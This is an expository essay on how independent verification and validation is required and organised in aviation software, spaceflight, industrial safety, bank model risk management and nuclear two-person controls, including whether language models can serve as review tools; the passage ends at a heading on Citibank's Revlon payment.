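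Qualification applies to an identified version of a tool in a particular environment, but a company that offers a model over the internet may change or withdraw it during a multi-year project. Rewording the model's instructions can also change its findings. The project therefore needs to freeze the model, its instructions and its settings.

A reasonable reply to this objection is that a project can keep the same model on its own computers for as long as it likes. This works for what the FAA calls "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, but not for "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in use. The project would miss improvements in newer models, but at TQL-5 much of the work of moving to a new version would be rerunning the tests, and a project with a good collection of seeded faults could automate most of that. Of the three difficulties, updates look the easiest to manage.

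Qualifying the model is much harder if it is used for more than its own check. TQL-4 requires accurate algorithms in the tool's requirements, but nobody has specified the algorithm by which a language model decides that code complies. At TQL-1, coverage measurements would reveal very little. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve complete coverage.

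The FAA nevertheless suggests in its roadmap that language models might automate software development, testing and requirements tracing with more assurance than people achieve by hand. It acknowledges that models may invent material or fail to meet some criteria, but observes that people also make errors in this work, and it calls research on the subject a high priority. It thinks a single AI system might eventually review all the material on an aircraft, which is too much for one person to read and remember.

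### Where the rules stood in late 2026

EASA made its most direct statement on AI tools in the September paper. It said regulators should consider the risk and how far people rely on a tool when deciding whether a tool used by an approved organisation needs qualification. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need it. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is close to DO-178C's existing rule, but the discussion paper is not binding.

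EASA's formal rules on AI were still unfinished in September 2026, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had yet to respond to public comments on its first regulatory proposal. That proposal, from November 2025, leaves generative AI, which includes language models, for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

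Alongside the rules, EASA publishes a concept paper that explores future guidance. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which extends the paper to more AI techniques and to operations where there may be no human present. EASA took comments until 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the proposed issue's opening chapters, reports that language models are now in scope and that EASA is cautiously open to off-the-shelf models, within strict limits on how critical their use may be.

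These limits concern AI in aviation systems, so they don't automatically apply to a tool that reviews code on the ground. The same is true of an earlier restriction that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, under which EASA would at first accept no machine-learning components containing Level A or B items. But if a review tool wrongly passes a faulty Level A program, that program will run on an aircraft.

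The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. Collins Aerospace, which developed the network that recommends cruising altitudes, agreed with the FAA on what evidence would be acceptable for it as Level D software. A project that wanted to use a language model to review code could propose a similar arrangement. The roadmap also included plans for a policy statement asking companies to disclose early if they intend to use AI in their systems or to develop documents. The FAA holds a company responsible for its evidence, however the company produces it.

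Standards bodies were working on more detailed rules. ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, summarised their progress in workshop slides in June 2026. EUROCAE and SAE, an American standards body, planned to publish a joint aviation standard on AI, ED-324/ARP6983, at the end of the year. ISO/IEC 22440, a more general standard on AI and functional safety, was still a draft and included an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

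### Whether another AI tool could do the verifying

EASA's paper does not define "independently", so a company might propose using a second language model to verify the first one's review. If that counted as full and independent verification, the first model might not need qualification.

But the project would then be relying on the second model unchecked, so by EASA's own principle it should qualify that model. Adding a third model to check the second would leave the third unchecked. If the two models checked each other, the project would still be relying on their agreement without verifying it. The chain of checks has to end with either a person who does the review or a qualified tool, and qualifying a language model for that role raises all the difficulties described above.

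If a project managed to qualify the second model, that model would be separate from the author under DO-178C's definition, because it would not have written the code or the first review. Under a literal reading, a fresh copy of the first model could also count as separate. That would be a poor reading of "independently", because two copies have far more in common than the generator and checker that used the same parser. If the purpose is to stop one misinterpretation from passing through both stages, the company should have to show that the second model catches errors the first one misses.

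The requirement to "fully" verify a model's output also limits what a company could gain from using one. When a model writes code, the reviews and tests in DO-178C already provide a way to verify it, and the project still saves time on writing. But fully verifying a model's code review means doing the review again, and a second model able to do that could have done the original review.

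## Separate organisations, managers and budgets

DO-178C requires the verifier to be someone other than the author, but lets both report to the same manager. Standards for spacecraft, industrial plants and cars require more independence when a failure could kill people. The verifier may need a different employer, a different chain of command, or a budget that the developer does not control.

### Three kinds of independence

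IEEE 1012 is a general standard for verification and validation from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body. An annex to the 2004 edition defines independent verification and validation (IV&V) by technical, managerial and financial independence, as NASA's handbook does, and sets out what each requires (IEEE, 2005). IEEE (2025) has since issued a new edition.

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem and how the system solves it. The rule on tools is the same as the National Academies committee's, except that off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use need no separate testing.

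Managerial independence means the checkers belong to an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers. They decide what to examine, how and when. They send their findings to the developers and the managers at the same time, so the developers can't approve or soften a report before the managers see it.

Financial independence means that an organisation outside development controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise, a project running late could spend that money on its own repairs and leave the analysis unfinished.

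IEEE describes five common arrangements and rates each one:

| Form | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | a separate organisation | rigorous | rigorous | rigorous |
| Modified | a separate company that reports to the firm managing development | rigorous | conditional | rigorous |
| Integrated | a separate organisation that works beside the developers | conditional | rigorous | rigorous |
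| Internal | other staff of the developer | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Embedded | the developer's staff, attending the developers' own reviews | minimal | minimal | minimal |

*An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (National Research Council, 1993) describes several arrangements for independent checking that the Shuttle programme had at once. IBM, which wrote software for the Shuttle, had an internal checking team that reported to a different part of the company from the programmers. This gave the team some managerial independence, but it shared IBM's culture and interest in profit. Two outside contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, brought a fresh view but reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director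 rather than to the Shuttle programme, but it lacked financial independence because the programme provided part of its money for this work.

Suppose the safety office had controlled its own budget and used it to place a reviewer in IBM's design meetings. She would have had managerial and financial independence but less technical independence, because she would have heard the programmers explain each requirement before she had worked out its meaning herself.

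These ratings involve some judgement. IEEE counts the modified form as financially independent because the checkers have a separate budget. The National Research Council committee was more critical of this form, pointing out that the checkers get their direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers.

### Scales that rise with the danger

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that depend on electronics, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, which is the most demanding. Someone must then carry out a functional safety assessment to judge whether the system is as safe as it needs to be.

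*Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from Yokogawa, a supplier of plant control systems, reproduces the standard's scale for how independent an assessor must be. At SIL 1, an independent person is enough. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. Where the standard gives two options, the more independent one suits a design that is new, complex or unlike the company's earlier work. For hazard analysis and other work on the plant as a whole, the requirement depends on the worst possible consequence instead. An independent person is enough if that is a minor injury, but an independent organisation is needed if very many people could die.

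IEC 61508 allows a company's own specialists to count as an "independent organisation" if they are separate from the developers in management and other resources. Many companies use outside assessors anyway, and Intertek (2026), a testing firm, advertises "organisational and managerial independence" for assessments at SIL 3 and above. If the developer hires and pays such a firm, though, the firm is not financially independent in IEEE's sense.

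ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Its scale of independence applies to "confirmation measures", which are reviews of key documents, audits of the process and an overall assessment. The assessor considers the results of the reviews and audits, according to the automotive engineering site 42how.

| Grade | What ISO 26262 asks for |
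| --- | --- |
| I0 | The measure is recommended. If the company carries it out, someone other than the author must do it. |
| I1 | The measure is mandatory, and someone other than the author must do it. |
| I2 | The checker must also be outside the author's team, with a different direct superior. |
| I3 | The checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product. |

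The overall assessment needs I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D, but the review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every level. This exception is sensible because the hazard analysis determines the ASIL, so grading a hazard too low would remove later checks, as assigning too low a software level does in aviation.

At their top grades, the standards compare as follows:

| Standard and grade | What the separation applies to | Separate management | Separate money or resources | Separate company |
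| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEEE 1012, integrity level 4 | verification and validation | yes | yes | typically |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | functional safety assessment | yes | yes | not necessarily |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | confirmation measures that need I3 | yes | yes | not necessarily |
| DO-178C, Level A | 30 or so objectives | no | no | no |

IEEE's level 4 covers software whose failure could cause deaths or the loss of a whole mission. IEEE notes that regulations and other standards generally require the classical form for such software, so the requirement usually comes from outside IEEE 1012.

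The IEC and ISO scales grade independence only by the checker's place in an organisation. IEEE's technical independence also requires the checker to form a fresh understanding of the problem.

### NASA's verification programme

NASA's programme grew out of the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), the National Research Council found two years after the accident that the company developing the Shuttle's software was also verifying and validating it. The council recommended giving the job to bodies outside both the Shuttle programme and the centres that developed and operated the Shuttle. In *Space Shuttle* (1991), Congress's audit office, the GAO, was still urging NASA to set up independent oversight of the software.

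NASA then planned to stop paying for the Shuttle's independent checkers in fiscal year 1993. The Shuttle Program Office argued that earlier investigators had not properly weighed the cost of extra oversight against its benefits. The National Academies committee opposed the cut and concluded that the checks were necessary. The office may have had a fair point about costs, but it ran the programme being checked, and financial independence is meant to prevent that conflict of interest.

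NASA established an agency-wide programme for independent software verification in 1993, based in Fairmont, West Virginia. Its checkers must cover human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion and certain other high-risk missions. They examine requirements, design, code and tests to judge whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it shouldn't, and cope with faults. Since they can't examine everything, they rank the software's functions by how much harm a fault could do and how likely one is, and examine the highest-ranked functions first.

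NASA (2026) used generative AI to extract every hazard involving software from a database shared by several spacecraft programmes. The most common types included commands sent at the wrong time, corrupted settings files, and redundant computers that all run the same faulty software. NASA suggested that checkers concentrate on the places where such hazards cluster, such as the logic that releases parachutes. The article does not mention any check on the AI's extraction.

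NASA's IV&V programme has its own budget, which protects it from project managers who need money but not from a general shortage of funds. NASA spent $37.5 million on the programme in fiscal year 2013, of which $25.2 million paid for checking and the rest for facilities and operations. The following year, NASA selected 17 projects for IV&V but could fund only 13. NASA's Office of Inspector General criticised the agency for spending too much on a building it did not own. Over roughly two decades, NASA had paid about $82.8 million to run and maintain the building, including $993,000 in 2010 to replace the roof.

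According to NASA's handbook, a project that qualifies for independent verification but gets no central funding must now pay for the checks itself or obtain a waiver. If it pays, the checker's money again comes from the developer's programme. This can still meet IEEE's definition if someone outside the project controls the money once the project hands it over.

There is little measurement of the benefits of this separation. NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More* reports that the programme closed 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects in fiscal year 2022, but this count doesn't show how many of those risks the developers would have caught themselves.

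A comparison between projects is better evidence. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* describes one by NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which used IV&V on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared their productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance with those of two similar past projects. IV&V improved neither the process nor the product. With only four projects, the laboratory could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the result may not apply to software that astronauts' lives depend on. Still, it is a reason to doubt that hiring a separate organisation always pays for itself.

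The National Research Council committee would probably have objected to judging IV&V by such results alone. It thought the greatest value came from constant feedback between the two teams, and the Air Force told the committee that the mere presence of capable checkers made developers more careful. Both effects are plausible but hard to count, because nobody reports the mistakes that programmers avoid.

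### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The FAA had approved the aircraft partly through Boeing's own employees. The agency lets an authorised manufacturer choose staff to examine designs and make some findings on its behalf. Federal rules required Boeing to give these employees enough authority to do the job and to keep conflicting duties and other interference from affecting their work. But Boeing employed and paid them, so by IEEE's definitions they had neither full managerial independence nor financial independence.

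*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by a panel of American and foreign aviation regulators, also reported signs of undue pressure on these employees. The survey shows that many of the people whom a rule against interference was meant to protect still felt exposed, although it cannot show that any particular finding would have been different without the pressure.

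Pressure was only part of the problem. The panel did not think delegation was unsafe in itself, provided the FAA stayed sufficiently involved, but it concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS on the 737 MAX to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. During development, Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail further. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers said they did not. Although those engineers had a separate employer, manager and budget, they could not question a change they did not know about.

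In December 2020 Congress passed a law that penalises supervisors who interfere with these employees, and requires the FAA to approve the people large aircraft manufacturers select for this role. Both measures deal mainly with managerial independence, but the manufacturers still pay the employees' salaries.

### What distance costs

The usual objection to separate organisations is that outsiders know less about the system and learn about problems later. The Air Force told the National Research Council committee that the further its checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. Mistakes found late cost more to fix, because by then other parts of the design depend on them.

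IEEE allows internal checkers where their knowledge of the system is worth more than an outsider's objectivity, and its integrated form gives up some technical independence for faster feedback. On the altitude project, an outsider might notice that "above 10,000 feet" excludes 10,000. A colleague who has worked on the aircraft for years is more likely to know that the altimeter sends nothing for a moment after the power comes on, and to ask what the warning does then.

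The objection is strongest where the main danger is honest error, because a checker needs to understand a system to find subtle faults in it. It is weaker where the main danger is pressure, because an insider who understands a fault may still keep quiet about it, as the 29% in Boeing's survey might have done.

A project that can afford it may use both kinds of checker, as the Shuttle programme did with IBM's internal team and the outside contractors. NASA now keeps its checkers in a separate organisation but has them attend the developers' reviews and technical meetings. The checkers learn of changes quickly this way, but they are also exposed to the developers' explanations.

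## Independence in the validation of bank models

Banking regulators also want someone other than a bank model's developer to check it, but their rules depend less on which organisation the checker belongs to than the spacecraft and industrial standards do. Since 2011, American regulators have asked whether the checker has good reasons to look for faults, enough knowledge to find them and enough power to get them fixed. A colleague of the developer may meet all of these conditions even when an outside consultant does not.

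For fifteen years the main American text was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017 with technical changes, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets out the full text. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

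### Models and model risk

Under SR 11-7, a model is a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. For example, a bank may feed a borrower's income, debts and payment history into a formula to estimate that the borrower has a 3% chance of default. A method that relies on expert judgement also counts if its output is a number.

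Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions that rely on wrong or misused model outputs. A lending formula might contain a mistake, such as treating monthly income as annual income. It might also be sound for salaried home buyers but do harm when the bank uses it for restaurant owners. Aviation engineers would look for the first problem through verification and the second through validation, while bank regulators call both checks validation.

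A reviewer can check the altitude program against a written requirement, but nobody can look up the correct estimate for a 30-year mortgage, and the bank may not learn for years whether 3% was a good one. Validators therefore spend much of their time examining the model author's assumptions.

### Incentives, competence and influence

The regulators' main idea in 2011 was "effective challenge", which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

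People who challenge a model have better incentives when they are further from its development. The FDIC text adds that validators should generally have no responsibility for building or using the model, and no stake in whether it passes. If a lending manager's bonus depends on how many loans she makes, nobody who works for her is well placed to argue that the model approves too many. The regulators also suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

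Competence includes knowledge of the business as well as of statistics. A good statistician who doesn't know that a restaurant's income varies by season may see nothing wrong with a formula that uses only one month's income.

Influence means that validators can challenge a model's authors and users, take their findings to more senior people, and get a response. In a bank, the person who finds the fault should have this authority, whereas DO-178C gives similar authority to quality assurance staff but not to the engineer who reviews the code. A bank should stop using a model with significant deficiencies, or use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are resolved. Validators still depend on management to enforce this, unlike the second approver of a large payment, who can block it by withholding approval.

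The regulators proposed judging influence by looking for cases in which a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of validation. This is more informative than an organisation chart, but it can mislead, because validators who demand trivial changes will leave a longer record of influence than those who review excellent models.

SR 11-7 also let developers and users do some of the validation where they were best placed to do it, but an independent party then had to review their work critically and carry out additional checks. Suppose the developer of the lending formula tests it on last year's loans, since she knows the data best, and leaves out borrowers with incomplete records. The independent reviewer can ask why she left them out and then rerun the test with them included, because repeating her test unchanged would add very little.

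The regulators warned that users of a model are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and may believe that the model is safe because decisions based on it have been profitable so far.

### How validators test a model

Validation has three main parts, which remain in SR 26-2. The first is conceptual soundness, or whether the design makes sense. Validators read the author's reasons for choosing the data, theory and assumptions, and look for evidence against them. If the lending formula is based on data from years when house prices were rising, a validator might ask whether struggling borrowers avoided default only because they could sell their homes at a profit. Validators can also change an input slightly and see how much the output changes. If cutting a borrower's income by 1% raises the predicted chance of default from 3% to 9%, the model is probably unstable.

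Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what actually happened. One common form is back-testing, which uses a period not used to develop the model. The FDIC text gives the example of value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its trading. If a model estimates the one-day VaR at $10 million with 99% confidence, losses should exceed $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred.

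If the model is accurate, a year of 250 trading days should therefore have two or three such losses. Suppose there are seven. If the days are unrelated, the chance of seven or more losses with an accurate model is about 1.4%, so the validator has good reason to investigate.

A lower trigger would catch more bad models but raise more false alarms. The table compares an accurate model with one whose losses exceed its VaR on two days in a hundred, twice as often as they should.

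| Investigate after | Chance of investigating the accurate model | Chance of missing the bad model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 large losses in a year | 11% | 44% |
| 7 large losses in a year | 1.4% | 76% |

Even with the lower trigger, a test on a year of data misses the bad model almost half the time. More years would help if the bank's positions and the markets stayed similar enough for old data to be relevant. The regulators also wanted banks to check whether large losses came close together. Seven within two weeks would suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent, even if the yearly total looked acceptable.

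Back-testing is better than most of the checks in DO-178C at exposing a mistake that both the author and the validator made, because the market's losses do not depend on what either of them believed. But it can only use events that have happened. Results from several calm years may provide almost no evidence of how a model will perform in a crisis, and back-testing a model of 30-year mortgages would require decades of results.

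Ongoing monitoring takes place after the bank starts using the model. Staff check that the data are still accurate, that nobody has changed the code without approval, and that customers and markets still resemble those the model was built for. They also study overrides, which are cases where people ignore or alter the model's output. If loan officers keep overruling the lending formula and their decisions turn out better, the formula probably needs revision.

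### When two models agree

Validators can compare a model with a second one, called a benchmark. A bank might value its derivatives every day with a fast model and occasionally compare the results with those of a slower, more accurate one. A large difference should prompt an investigation, though it does not show which model is wrong.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret. Suppose the bank's formula predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and a vendor's formula predicts 2.1%. If both formulas were fitted to data from the same boom years, they may agree because they share a mistaken assumption. The regulators warned that a close match can give a bank "a false degree of comfort". They also described common-cause failure, without using the term, when they asked banks to consider what happens if several models rely on common assumptions, data or methods, since one error can then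 affect them all.

A benchmark also provides only evidence, in the form of another estimate. Somebody still has to decide what the difference between the estimates means, question the original model's author and get the bank to act. A bank that buys a second model therefore still needs a validator, even if that model comes from a different company and uses entirely different data.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

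In January 2012, nine months after the regulators issued SR 11-7, a separate review group at JPMorgan Chase approved a seriously flawed VaR model. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. These positions had pushed the bank over its VaR limit. The new model, which the office had developed itself, roughly halved the reported risk. The positions lost about $6 billion that year.

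JPMorgan's own task force described the model's problems in a January 2013 report. Staff ran the model on a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 90 to 110, the formula gave 10% (20/200) instead of 20% (20/100). The task force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility, but could not determine the exact effect on VaR.

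The reviewers concentrated on the method and on test results from the office, and did only limited back-testing. They noticed that the manual spreadsheets were prone to error but approved the model anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the calculation. Nobody later checked whether it had.

Of the three conditions, influence failed most clearly, because the bank used the model without fixing a real weakness that the reviewers had found. Incentives failed too, because the office that built the model stood to gain from a lower figure and pressed the reviewers to finish quickly. A lack of competence is harder to blame. The reviewers knew enough to distrust the spreadsheets, and recognising the difference between an average and a sum takes no special expertise. They might have found the error if they had recalculated a few results from the raw data.

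The old model was a useful benchmark because it estimated about twice as much risk as the new one on the same positions. The office considered it too conservative. Perkin-Elmer's staff had dismissed the warnings about the Hubble mirror in much the same way.

Better back-testing could have helped to settle the matter, though not immediately. If a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution and its model reports half the correct VaR, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 12% of days instead of 1%. That is about 31 days a year, too many for a validator to overlook, but there is about an even chance of seeing none in the first five days. A bank in a hurry can easily approve such a model before seeing enough of these losses to reveal the error, unless it can test the model on past positions.

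### What changed in April 2026

SR 11-7 had already treated independence as a means to an end, and the FDIC text says it should be "judged by actions and outcomes". SR 26-2 may therefore not have dropped the requirement for a separate validator, even though the Federal Reserve and the other agencies wrote in it that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

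The larger differences are in the details:

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who challenges | objective, informed parties with incentives, competence and influence | individuals with expertise, sufficient independence to maintain objectivity, and the standing to effect change |
| Separation | validators generally do not build or use the model and have no stake in the result | banks should have clear accountability for conflicts of interest, such as those between development and validation groups |
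| Validation by the author | allowed, if an independent party reviews it and does more work | no equivalent rule, though outcomes analysis may include tests from development |
| Repeat reviews | at least once a year | timing varies with the model and its use |
| Use before validation | acceptable if validation is not feasible, with other controls | acceptable in some circumstances, such as urgent business need, with attention to suitable controls |
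| Serious deficiencies | no use, or very tight constraints, until resolved | corrective action may be warranted |

SR 26-2 keeps the guidance on competence and influence almost unchanged, under new names. It covers incentives in less detail, with no advice on validators' pay or on a culture that encourages people to ask questions. It also drops the rule on authors' own tests. A bank could reasonably reuse an author's tests, and the agencies no longer explicitly tell it to have someone independent add others.

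The definition of a model is also narrower. It now covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations. JPMorgan's VaR model would still qualify because it applied statistical theory. But regulators warned in 2011 that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk", and SR 26-2 contains no such warning.

JPMorgan's experience partly supports the emphasis on rigour. The bank had a separate review group, and a more careful reviewer in the same position might have found the error. But the pressure to approve the model quickly came from people who wanted a lower number, and a reviewer who can resist such pressure is more likely to have time to be careful. Rigour therefore depends partly on organisational structure, which SR 26-2 treats as secondary.

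The agencies also weakened the consequences of not following the guidance. They say a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with SR 26-2, although they may still act if insufficient management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) draws the same distinction. An examiner who learned that a bank's reviewers had never followed up on a risky spreadsheet would therefore need to argue that this was unsafe, not just that the guidance recommends something better.

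SR 26-2 is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The FDIC's earlier threshold was $1 billion, with exceptions for smaller banks whose models were unusually significant, complex or risky. SR 26-2 makes similar exceptions.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the old guidance was designed to reduce the risk of using bad models, while the revision recognises the risk of not using models at all. That concern is legitimate, since a bank that spends months validating a minor improvement may keep using a worse model in the meantime. But it supports lighter checks on models that matter little, which SR 11-7 already allowed, more than it supports weaker checks on models that could ruin a bank.

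### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 does not apply to generative AI, or to agentic AI, which can take actions as well as produce answers, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, so it applies to a machine-learning model that estimates the chance of default, but not to a language model that reads the loan application and recommends a decision. The agencies expect a bank to determine the controls for such a language model through its own risk management practices.

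In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the revision, the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would invite comments on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI, but would not impose rules. It was still only a plan in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

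Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a post from an open-source group for financial firms, presents it as a chance for the industry to influence later rules and denies that the regulators are retreating. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is less optimistic, because bankers must sort out many of the problems themselves for now. Both can be right, but only the second describes the position of a bank that already uses an AI agent.

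By October, the three agencies were asking banks how they limit AI agents, who approves the agents' actions and whether people can shut the agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Examiners did not wait for new guidance to ask these questions, which are more about controlling a system in use than about who validated it beforehand.

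On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. The agency suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant "more independent validation", and it judges seriousness by what could go wrong rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can send payments may therefore need more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

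The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in a client summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that the framework lets banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their work to the possible consequences, how fast the system changes and how much it depends on outside suppliers. Steptoe, another law firm, notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the OCC recognizes that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or its supplier keeps updating it. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

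None of this settles whether a bank may use AI as the validator. A language model could read the documentation for a lending formula, list the assumptions that the author never tested and write additional tests. This might be valuable, but neither SR 26-2 nor the OCC's April bulletin offers evidence of how well language models do it. Since SR 26-2 assigns effective challenge to "individuals" with organisational standing, a person would still have to assess the findings and press for changes, whatever incentives or standing an AI system might one day have. The OCC divided the work in a similar way when it wrote its framework, using AI to help prepare the text and having a person review, edit and approve it.

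### Britain and Canada

Britain has kept a more explicit requirement for independence. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, made independent validation one of the five principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23. The principles took effect in May 2024 for banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The authority expects validators to challenge the development and use of models continually, independently and effectively. It also wants a named senior manager to be responsible for model risk management, which gives validators someone to approach when a business ignores a finding.

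SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI. It covers a language model if the bank's use of it meets the general definition of a model. The authority lists difficulty in explaining results among the factors that can make a model more complex and so deserving of closer scrutiny.

Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, went further in the final version of its Guideline E-23, published in September 2025, by expressly including AI and machine-learning methods in the definition of a model. The guideline takes effect in May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. It calls for independent review of models, with more intensive review where the risk is greater. A Canadian bank that uses a language model to help decide on loans will therefore have to review it through the same process as its older credit models, while an American bank can design a separate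 process.

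## Controls that need two people

A bank can use a model even if its validator objects. Two-person control gives the second person more power. It requires two authorised people for an act, each able to recognise and stop a wrong or unauthorised step. The United States applies it to nuclear weapons, and banks apply a looser version to payments. Hospitals and breast-screening programmes also use pairs of people, mainly to catch mistakes, and researchers have measured how well this works in both settings.

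### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

In a 1996 safety manual, the Department of Defense required at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule made an exception. Each had to understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. Anyone with physical access to a weapon also had to qualify under a personnel reliability programme.

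The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) replaced an earlier manual and kept a reliability programme. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for designing and building the weapons, had a similar rule for its own staff. Its *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* also requires each person to be able to detect a wrong step.

Suppose a technician is replacing a component in a weapon, and the second person is a guard with a spotless record. The guard would notice if the technician tried to walk off with a part, but couldn't tell if the technician connected the wrong cable, by mistake or on purpose, so the pair does not satisfy the rule. A second technician who knows the job but is facing away to fill in a logbook doesn't satisfy it either.

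The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from a two-person team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is a category of secret information about how someone might defeat the controls on a weapon's use. The instruction gives no reason for the ban, but presumably the department doesn't want the people who know most about defeating the controls to be able to reach the weapons.

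The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) describes the aim as ensuring that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". This covers both honest mistakes and malice. The second person has to be present during the work because a later inspection would be enough for mistakes but might come too late to stop someone who means harm.

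| | Double check | Two-person control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main danger | a slip or a misreading | a malicious act, or one made under threat |
| When the second person acts | preferably afterwards, without having watched | during the act |
| What the second person must do | notice the error | notice the wrong step and stop it |
| Typical failure | both people make the same mistake | both people collude |

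The rule also protects against coercion. A kidnapper who holds one officer's family still needs the other officer's cooperation. In missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time available, according to *Two-man rule* from The President and the Bomb. Collusion is harder to prevent, which is one reason for the Defense Department to continuously evaluate the reliability of people who work under the rule.

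The Air Force allows people to break the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens staff or the security of a weapon. The rule governs how people handle weapons, but not who decides to use them. Under American policy, the president alone makes that decision.

The first person can also influence a second person who is present, as with the throttle valve in the Energy Department's guide. A nuclear technician who hears her partner explain why a cable is the right one may come to believe it too.

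### Dual control in banks

Banks call their version dual control. One employee enters a payment, and the software holds it until a different employee approves it. A clerk who wants to send the bank's money to her own account therefore needs an accomplice or a colleague's password.

Dual control gives weaker protection against mistakes, because it depends on what the approver checks the payment against. An approver who opens the original invoice can see that it is for $7.8 million and that the clerk has typed $78 million. An approver who looks only at the clerk's entry may not notice the error, because the form is properly completed.

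#### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

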